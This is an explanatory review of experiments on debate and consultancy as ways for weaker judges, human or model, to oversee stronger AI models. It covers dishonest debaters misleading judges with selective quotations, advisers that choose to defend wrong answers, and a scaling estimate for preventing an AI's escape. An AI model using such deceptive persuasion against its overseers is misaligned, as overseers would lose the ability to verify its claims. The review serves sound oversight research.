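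A judge scores high in such an experiment mostly because the adviser can find the right answer and tries to give it. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the adviser's answers, right or wrong. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, the judge scores 77%. If the adviser deliberately chooses only wrong answers, the same judge scores 10%, a risk that can't be seen from the first score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case called OpenTrust, in which the judge always accepts the adviser's answer. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% despite providing no oversight.

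Roger's argument requires true answers to be easier to defend, though it doesn't rely on the adviser's good intentions. Khan, replying to the post, saw no reason to expect true answers to have this advantage when the judge hears only one side. An expert could give a non-expert a plausible argument that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either. In a debate the judge must choose between the two arguments, and comparing them may expose the bad one. If the false case is at least as convincing as the true one, an adviser that wants to deceive can do so every time when it chooses its answer, but only half the time when someone assigns it.

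In a discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. It was unclear whether an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible would eventually defend answers it thinks are wrong. Roger suggested adding a tiny reward for wrong answers to test whether training pushes the adviser towards honesty or the adviser had just happened to stay honest.

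The 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the model chose its own answers. Accuracy fell as the reward rose, so true answers were evidently not always the easiest to defend to that judge. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model knew when its answers were wrong.

Debate has some of the same weaknesses. Roger notes that either method can fail if a few bad answers are enough to cause a catastrophe, since training corrects a model only after it has misbehaved. Either can also fail if a model deliberately avoids trying good arguments during training, because training can only reinforce what the model tries.

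### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure directly how much better a model does by defending the truth. For each question they run the protocol twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Their *agent score difference* is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. The two numbers come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. A positive difference rewards honesty and a negative one rewards deception.

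| Example | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, and a judge who believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One adviser, and a judge who is a little more skeptical of lies | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Direct judging, by a judge who leans towards the truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Debate, after which the judge is 80% sure of the truth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

OpenTrust now scores zero, no matter how honest today's models are. In direct judging, the model gets more reward for agreeing with what the judge already thinks. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the researchers are scoring, so the two probabilities do add up to 1. The measure then depends only on how strongly the judge favors the truth. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide in such a debate, but not with a single adviser.

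A small demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models as debaters and advisers. Its scoring replaced the logarithms with squared errors, giving a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, direct judging 1.24, and a single argument that the judge could not question 1.23. Consultancy in which the judge could ask questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers suggest that the conversation gave advisers more opportunity to manipulate the judge. But they also told these advisers, but not the debaters, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The comparison with direct judging is more informative, and debate had only a modest advantage over it.

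The measure relies on current models that are told to act deceptively, and a model that really wants to deceive might be far better at it. It also needs questions with known answers. An average can hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded, and a deceptive model would look for exactly those questions, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining the worst cases as well. A protocol can also reward honesty and still give wrong answers, because a model that is sincerely mistaken will defend its mistake.

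### Weighing one model's answer today

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer to a hard question is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Open consultancy is the closer match, since nobody tells the chatbot which answer to defend. The user can ask follow-up questions, but every reply comes from the model whose answer is in doubt.

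In Zhang and colleagues' method, a user accepts an answer only after it passes a series of checks, with separate limits on how often false claims are accepted and true ones rejected. One of their examples is checking a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements. An organizer who checks 20 requirements at random will miss the problem about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). More checks would reduce this risk but make the organizer more likely to reject a sound schedule. If the organizer wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, 20 checks will reject a perfect schedule about a third of the time. The method requires claims that can be broken down into checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and a ten-year research plan rarely contains such claims.

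## Experiments where debaters see evidence the judge cannot

The best-known evidence that judges can tell real flaws from invented ones (premise 2) comes from hidden-evidence experiments, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. The judge has to rely on what the debaters choose to reveal, knowing that one of them is defending a false answer.

### A story the judge hasn't read

The main experiments use QuALITY, a collection of reading questions. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write difficult multiple-choice questions about it. One group of readers then answered the questions with no time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword.

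The researchers kept 6,737 questions that careful readers considered clear and answerable. About half of these are labeled "hard" because most of the hurried readers got them wrong. On the hard questions, a majority vote of three careful readers was right 89% of the time.

To set up a debate, experimenters usually take a hard four-option question and keep only the right answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Most of the texts are little-known science fiction stories, many from the 1950s to 1970s, so a judge can rarely answer from general knowledge.

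A dishonest debater could make up a plot, so debaters can support their claims with verified quotations. In the version used by Khan and colleagues, a program checks whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. The check proves only that the words appear in the story, so a debater can still misrepresent what they mean.

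### Two early failures

The first tests on QuALITY showed no benefit from the debaters' arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supported by one to three excerpts from the story. Each writer argued for an assigned answer without responding to the other side.

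The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story, so the evidence was hard to find but not fully hidden. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw both sides' excerpts, and on the rest they saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments didn't help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments.

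One possible reason was that nobody had rebutted the debaters' arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a written rebuttal to each argument. They also chose the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without.

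### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with judges who could not see the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of whom belonged to New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate.

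Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1. One who reaches 90% for the right answer after asking for two more rounds scores about −0.25. This rewards judges for being honest about their uncertainty and for not prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

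Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies with an assigned adviser. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed about 3.5% of the story. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% and ending the session immediately.

The evidence for the ten-point difference in accuracy is not especially strong. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The researchers also introduced consultancy only partway through the project, by which time the mix of participants had changed. The difference remained barely statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between judges.

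### How an opponent exposes a selective quotation

One question concerns *The Cool War*, a spy story in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to serve as scapegoats for his own plans. The second answer is correct.

In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling his customers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is real, and after the opening statements the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The honest debater replied that the sale comes before Pashkov betrays the Cubans, and quoted two later passages as proof. In the first, Pashkov has stolen an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. In the second, an official reports finding the invoice. The judge noticed that these events came after the sale and that the dishonest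 debater hadn't disputed them. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

Another judge considered the same question with a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer and relied on the same line. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence someone arguing the other side would use. The adviser mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans but left out the planted invoice. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, still suspecting that the adviser was hiding something.

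The judge in the consultancy asked a good question but could not tell whether the answer was complete. Judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In debate, the opponent has the knowledge and the incentive to supply that evidence.

### Where GPT-4 fell short

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and adviser, still with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

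GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated it poorly at responding to its opponent's arguments.

When defending a wrong answer, GPT-4 also fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. An opponent adds little when the judge can already catch most lies. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they could rule out an answer once they spotted an obvious lie but still had some doubt after hearing an honest argument.

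### Debates between stronger models

Khan and colleagues got much better results in early 2024, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo. Debates had three rounds, with both debaters writing up to 150 words each at the same time. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts, and another model that couldn't see the story chose the most convincing one. The main experiment with human judges collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions.

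The table compares the two successful studies. "One adviser" means consultancy with an assigned answer.

| Study and judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

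The model judge scored 48% without help, about the same as random guessing, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the stories in training. The human judges' 60% without help came from a separate set of 24 questions, so their 28-point gain from debate is only approximate. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy for human judges is more reliable, because they answered the same questions under both methods.

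Human judges also had a fairly good sense of when their verdicts were right. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In the smaller experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

### Why these studies succeeded

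Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons their result differed from the earlier failures. Debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Judges could ask questions. Judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to pay attention to the debate.

Later results cast doubt on the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read the transcript. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker model judges became less accurate as the debate went on. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to debate on QuALITY, also found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. Both tests of debate length used model judges, so longer debates may still help human judges.

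Verified quotations were clearly important, but they weren't new. Judges in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues also had genuine excerpts from both sides, and those excerpts helped them. The two early studies tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the excerpts. The later studies compared judges who saw a debate, including both sides' quotations, with judges who had quotations from one side or none. By this more generous standard, the single-turn study would also have been a modest success, since its judges did better with excerpts and arguments than with the story alone.

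Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers still let debaters argue freely because this was more natural for human readers. Of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

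Better debaters probably explain much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo, although the researchers also changed the instructions and selected the best drafts. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question.

No study varied these factors one at a time, but the most likely explanation is that debate helped when judges had no other access to the story and at least one debater could find the right passages.

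### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Debate would be less promising if greater skill mainly helped debaters mislead the judge. To test this, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of differing skill from four language models by varying how many drafts each debater wrote and whether it revised its arguments in response to criticism. The debaters played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

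*Persuasiveness* here means how often a debater wins. For each pair of debaters, the researchers ran every question twice and swapped the answers, so that neither debater benefited from having the easier side. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

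A 100-point rating advantage means winning about 64% of the time, and a 200-point advantage about 76%. The ratings require no answer key, so a developer could use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The researchers also used the answer key to rate each debater separately on defending right answers and defending wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge's accuracy in these debates is how often the copy defending the right answer wins. Accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating for each of three model judges. In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

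With a single adviser, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. This is partly because a judge who always believes an assigned adviser is right only half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael points out that the model judge in this experiment was too trusting and believed the adviser about 90% of the time. The upward trend in debate doesn't depend on this flaw, since Michael reports that it also appeared in the later work with Arnesen, which used a better-calibrated judge.

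These results are encouraging, but being more persuasive partly meant being better at using the story. The choice of language model had the largest effect on a debater's rating. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones made up quotations more often. The experiment shows that judges benefit when both debaters get better at the whole task, including finding evidence, but not that judges would benefit if both got better at rhetoric alone.

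The models were also only mildly optimized to win. The researchers picked the best of at most 32 drafts rather than training the models to win. All the models had been through RLHF, which tends to make them less likely to defend falsehoods. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that their human debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy.

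### Finding evidence or following an argument

The main objection to all these experiments is that the judge lacks only information. Once the honest debater finds the relevant passage, the judge can see why it matters. A judge of a superhuman proposal might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning that connects them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, citing work by Kenton and colleagues, argues that experiments should also include gaps between debaters and judges in reasoning, creativity and general knowledge.

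Judges' errors in the Khan experiment support this objection. The most common cause of mistakes after a debate was the honest debater's choice of quotations, and only 2% of the mistakes involved an invalid step in the judge's own logic. The task seldom required difficult logic from the judge. Michael and colleagues also report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. That is reassuring about reading questions, but a story offers few opportunities to hide a false step in a very long argument.

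Khan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and give several reasons for their design. Hiding the story forces the judge to use the debate, which a judge who already knew something about the subject could ignore. It also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, which matters because trivial points easily misled the weaker ones. A long story usually contains passages that debaters can quote for either answer. On other kinds of questions, models assigned a wrong answer often admitted that it was wrong, which makes the judge look accurate without testing its judgment.

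*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used the same design. It argues that a judge who sees only the transcript has to decide by the quality of the arguments, so the result depends more on the debaters' reasoning. This is a fair point about the debaters, but it doesn't answer the objection about the judge. Michael and colleagues defend the design better. They argue that future AI systems will know far more than they can show a supervisor, so it matters whether a judge can reach the right answer after seeing a small fraction of the evidence.

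Khan and colleagues also chose QuALITY because debate hadn't worked elsewhere. With GPT-4 debaters helping it on exam questions, Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better than it did alone. They suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. QuALITY was a sensible choice for developing the method, but debate's best-known successes therefore come from a task the researchers recommended partly because debate worked on it. The results also come from models of 2023 and early 2024, which were far less capable, both as debaters and as judges, than those available in late 2026.

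These experiments still support part of premise 2. A judge who hasn't read a source can often recognize a misleading quotation from it once an opponent supplies the missing passage. This should carry over fairly well to disputes about the contents of a contract or a long record of a coding agent's work.

No passage in a ten-year research plan could settle whether the plan would work. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates on other subjects could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics, but they note that a stronger model may have knowledge it can't easily cite or verify.

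## Experiments where the judge sees everything but is less able

In the visible-evidence setting, the judge sees the same material as the debaters and differs from them only in ability, which addresses the main objection to the hidden-evidence studies. No missing passage can reveal the right answer, so the judge has to recognize a flaw in reasoning (premise 2) to reach the right verdict. Most of the experiments below use a weaker language model as the judge.

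### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other arrangements on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task and two possible answers per question. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. The judge saw everything in the other six, which covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, general exam questions, common misconceptions, and college questions with images. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate and consultancy. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B.

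On the visible-evidence tasks too, judges did better with debate than with an assigned adviser. But the adviser is a weak baseline, and direct judging was much harder to beat, as the results for the five text-only tasks show.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct judging |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better, though chance alone would produce such a gap about 4% of the time |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
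| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, also showed no clear difference. But when a text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. In a separate test with several debaters, stronger debaters made little difference to accuracy on text tasks where the judge could see all the evidence, although they had helped considerably in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

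The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided incorrectly. Twelve came from a logic task in which the debaters defend two chains of simple statements, one of them altered to be false. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In those cases premise 1 held but premise 2 failed. The other twelve concerned common misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a convenient reading. Because the researchers read only debates that the judge got wrong, this sample doesn't show how often judges miss a flaw that somebody has shown them.

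Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly to blame, because developers mostly train models to answer questions and seldom to weigh arguments. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

The results were more encouraging when the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges who heard an opponent argue against that answer noticed far more often when it was wrong than judges who heard only an adviser, though they accepted it somewhat less often when it was right. In the terms of the first section, an opponent lowered both *t* and *f*, but lowered *f* more.

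### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used this second arrangement in their 2026 experiment. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree, so neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. Both then make two speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

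The researchers used 976 programming problems, with solutions graded by hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
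| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Each of the two F1 scores that make up macro-F1, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones, is

2*c* / (2*c* + *e*),

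where *c* is the number of correct verdicts on solutions of that kind and *e* is the total number of mistaken verdicts on solutions of both kinds. The next table works this out for the first pairing, using the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report and scaling them to 1,000 programs, of which about 737 were right.

| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs approved | 702 | 703 |
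| Right programs rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong programs approved | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 103 | 176 |
| F1, right programs | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1, wrong programs | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Debate left *t* at about 95% and cut *f* from 61% to 33%. The gap between *t* and *f*, which is the proposer's incentive to be right, grew from 34 to 62 percentage points.

The size of this gain depends on how the researchers instructed the judge. They originally told it to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to construct its own test of the program, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct code. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in open consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more robust. They did not repeat the puzzles with simpler instructions, so poor instructions might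 also explain part of the gains there.

The benefit did not come just from hearing a second model. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second adviser that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge showed no clear improvement over having a single adviser, and the smaller one did worse.

### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold:

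1. The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
2. The judge checks the critic's claims and doesn't merely summarize them as testimony.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points better. To measure how often judges did their own checking, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 88% of these cases, in both full consultancies and full debates. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

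One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program has to build a tree with a given number of points so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the two branches as 1. The proposer's program refused only totals below 3, so when asked for a total of 3 it returned a tree with a total of 5. A judge who saw only the program tried the examples in the problem statement, which all worked, and approved it. In the debate, the critic argued that *n* points always give a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, made up a test that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

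In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic also found that the program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge wrote a table of test cases with the correct output for 0, citing a special rule that the program didn't contain. It then approved the program with 99% confidence.

The rebuttals did not measurably help the judges. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's first assessment did as well as those who read the whole debate, and in the successful pairings they reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. A developer who only needs a verdict can therefore save money by leaving out the rebuttals. With the Opus models, this cut the cost per puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76.

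This finding also limits what the experiment can show about the theory of debate. In the PSPACE theorem, debate gets its power from a long alternation of moves, and one proposal followed by one reply can settle far fewer questions. Elasky and colleagues have shown that a single good critique helps, but not that an extended debate does. Their tasks may have been unable to show the value of a longer exchange, since one failing input is enough to refute a program. The experiment also leaves open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

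The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might explain the pattern just as well. No human checked Claude's labels of the judges' behavior. The two null results make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely, but they do not prove that debate had no effect.

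A further experiment supports the idea that the critic's advantage over the judge matters. The researchers gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the debaters' model. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the new judge was much better at assessing a single adviser (0.81 instead of 0.69) but barely better at judging debates (0.84 instead of 0.83). The original judge's score with debate was still slightly higher than the stronger judge's score with a single adviser.

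However, the critic's own ability seems to set an approximate limit on the judge's performance. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's assessment ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. By the reported error rates, the critics endorsed between about a fifth (Gemini) and half (Opus and gpt-oss) of the wrong solutions, although each critic was a copy of the model that had written them. Premise 1 therefore often failed even without obfuscated arguments, because the critic overlooked the mistake. On the puzzles, critics often did so by accepting the proposer's rule and checking the solution against it. These critics were also free to say what they thought, so it is unclear how well the judges would resist a critic that was trying to mislead them.

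### Finding a fault and avoiding one

People hope critics can help partly because of an older idea that finding a fault in a solution is easier than producing a faultless one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the complexity class NP. If so, a model might be able to point out mistakes in its own work that it could not avoid.

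"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" (Saunders et al., 2022) describes a model trained to summarize some aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticize summaries. Human evaluators who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. A person had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of the summaries, and evaluators found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The criticisms the evaluators submitted were about as likely to be valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the improvement did not come from accepting more bad objections.

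Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing it. For example, a question about how to deal with climate change may depend on hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. A model may also be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, they chose the better of two summaries either by the model's own rating or by the most serious valid criticism it could write. The rating worked better, and this remained true for larger models. This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words, and that therefore can't help a judge who has to check a stated objection.

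The results from 2026 show that debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at producing them. Every debater tested by Elasky and colleagues had this advantage, including those in the two pairings where debate failed. The models solved 60 to 74% of the problems but classified 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. Comparing a model's checking with its own problem-solving doesn't show whether it can tell a particular judge anything new. A critic doesn't help a judge who can already spot the same mistakes or who can't follow the objection.

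### Letting the advisers settle it themselves

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, perhaps the experts should try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 very hard exam questions, mostly in the sciences, on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In a debate, both models had to keep defending their original answers. In the cooperative version, each model identified the main point of disagreement, reconsidered it, and could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weak judge then read the transcript and chose an answer.

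| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct judging | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's own answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. On average, the debates therefore did not help these judges decide which side to believe. They did better when they read two separate cases, so the exchange of arguments may even have confused judges at this level of ability.

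The advantage of cooperation depended on the judge. For one pair of advisers, Jiang and colleagues also tested a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from a conflict between experts, whereas weaker judges find it easier to confirm an agreement.

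But there is little sign that the weak judges confirmed anything. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The advisers had in effect made the decision, and simply believing the better adviser would have been slightly more accurate. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest and warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer. Cooperation therefore provides almost no supervision of untrusted models, though it may be a good way to get answers from models one already trusts.

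### How far below the debaters can a judge be?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the success of supervision depends on the difference in ability. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. If one model is rated 400 points above another, people should prefer its answers about 91% of the time.

They then had 13 models debate and judge one another, and rated each model separately in both roles. They applied the formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters to predict how often a judge will reach the right verdict from the difference between its rating and the debaters'. By fitting lines to these ratings, they could predict results for any difference in general ability. Their predictions also cover supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises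 the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time succeed overall 64% of the time.

The predicted success rate generally falls as the gap grows. At 400 points, it is 51.7% for debate even with the best number of stages, less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. The same method gives 10.0% for finding hidden malicious behavior in code and 9.4% for preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario. Comparing these rates directly with debate's is misleading because a random player almost never wins those games.

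That number is an extrapolation. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. The debates also used just 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of these the judges' ratings barely rose with general ability. More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that judges generally improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant, so more capable debaters were no better at producing wrong verdicts. If this continued to hold, a judge of fixed ability would not necessarily do worse as debaters became more capable.

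Whether debate helps may depend more on how easily the judge can check an objection than on the size of the ability gap. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, compared with five in eight for its debaters, yet it gained 14 points from debate. The judges in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues were right about a fifth of the time on their own, and with debate they did no better than a coin toss. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge can test an objection to a puzzle by comparing grids cell by cell, while an objection in graduate-level chemistry may be as hard to assess as the original answer.

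Going by these results, debate should help a judge far less able than the debaters when a critic can reduce its objection to something the judge can check. When the critic can't, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts should fall towards chance. For example, a critic might point out that two stages of a research plan need the same equipment in the same month, which any reader could confirm. But the judge may have no such way to check an objection that the plan's central method won't scale.

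Even this prediction is a large extrapolation. The successes come from programs and puzzles with exact answers, and from critics that had no reason to deceive. Small changes in the judge's instructions halved one of the gains. Model judges may also be poor stand-ins for people, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that the two respond differently to debate.

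## Human judges: prior beliefs, persuasion and juries

Premise 2 requires a judge who can recognize a real flaw and is less easily swayed by invented ones. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell treated people's ability to do this as something that has to be tested in experiments. UK AISI's research agenda on human judges still draws on their paper.

Recchia and colleagues describe an ideal judge who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which answer the supervised model favors. Real judges often meet neither condition. A minister choosing between pension reforms already has views about pensions, and anyone assessing an AI system's plan knows that the system recommends it.

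### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten science and technology topics that few people know well, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants who believed the true and false statements roughly equal. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

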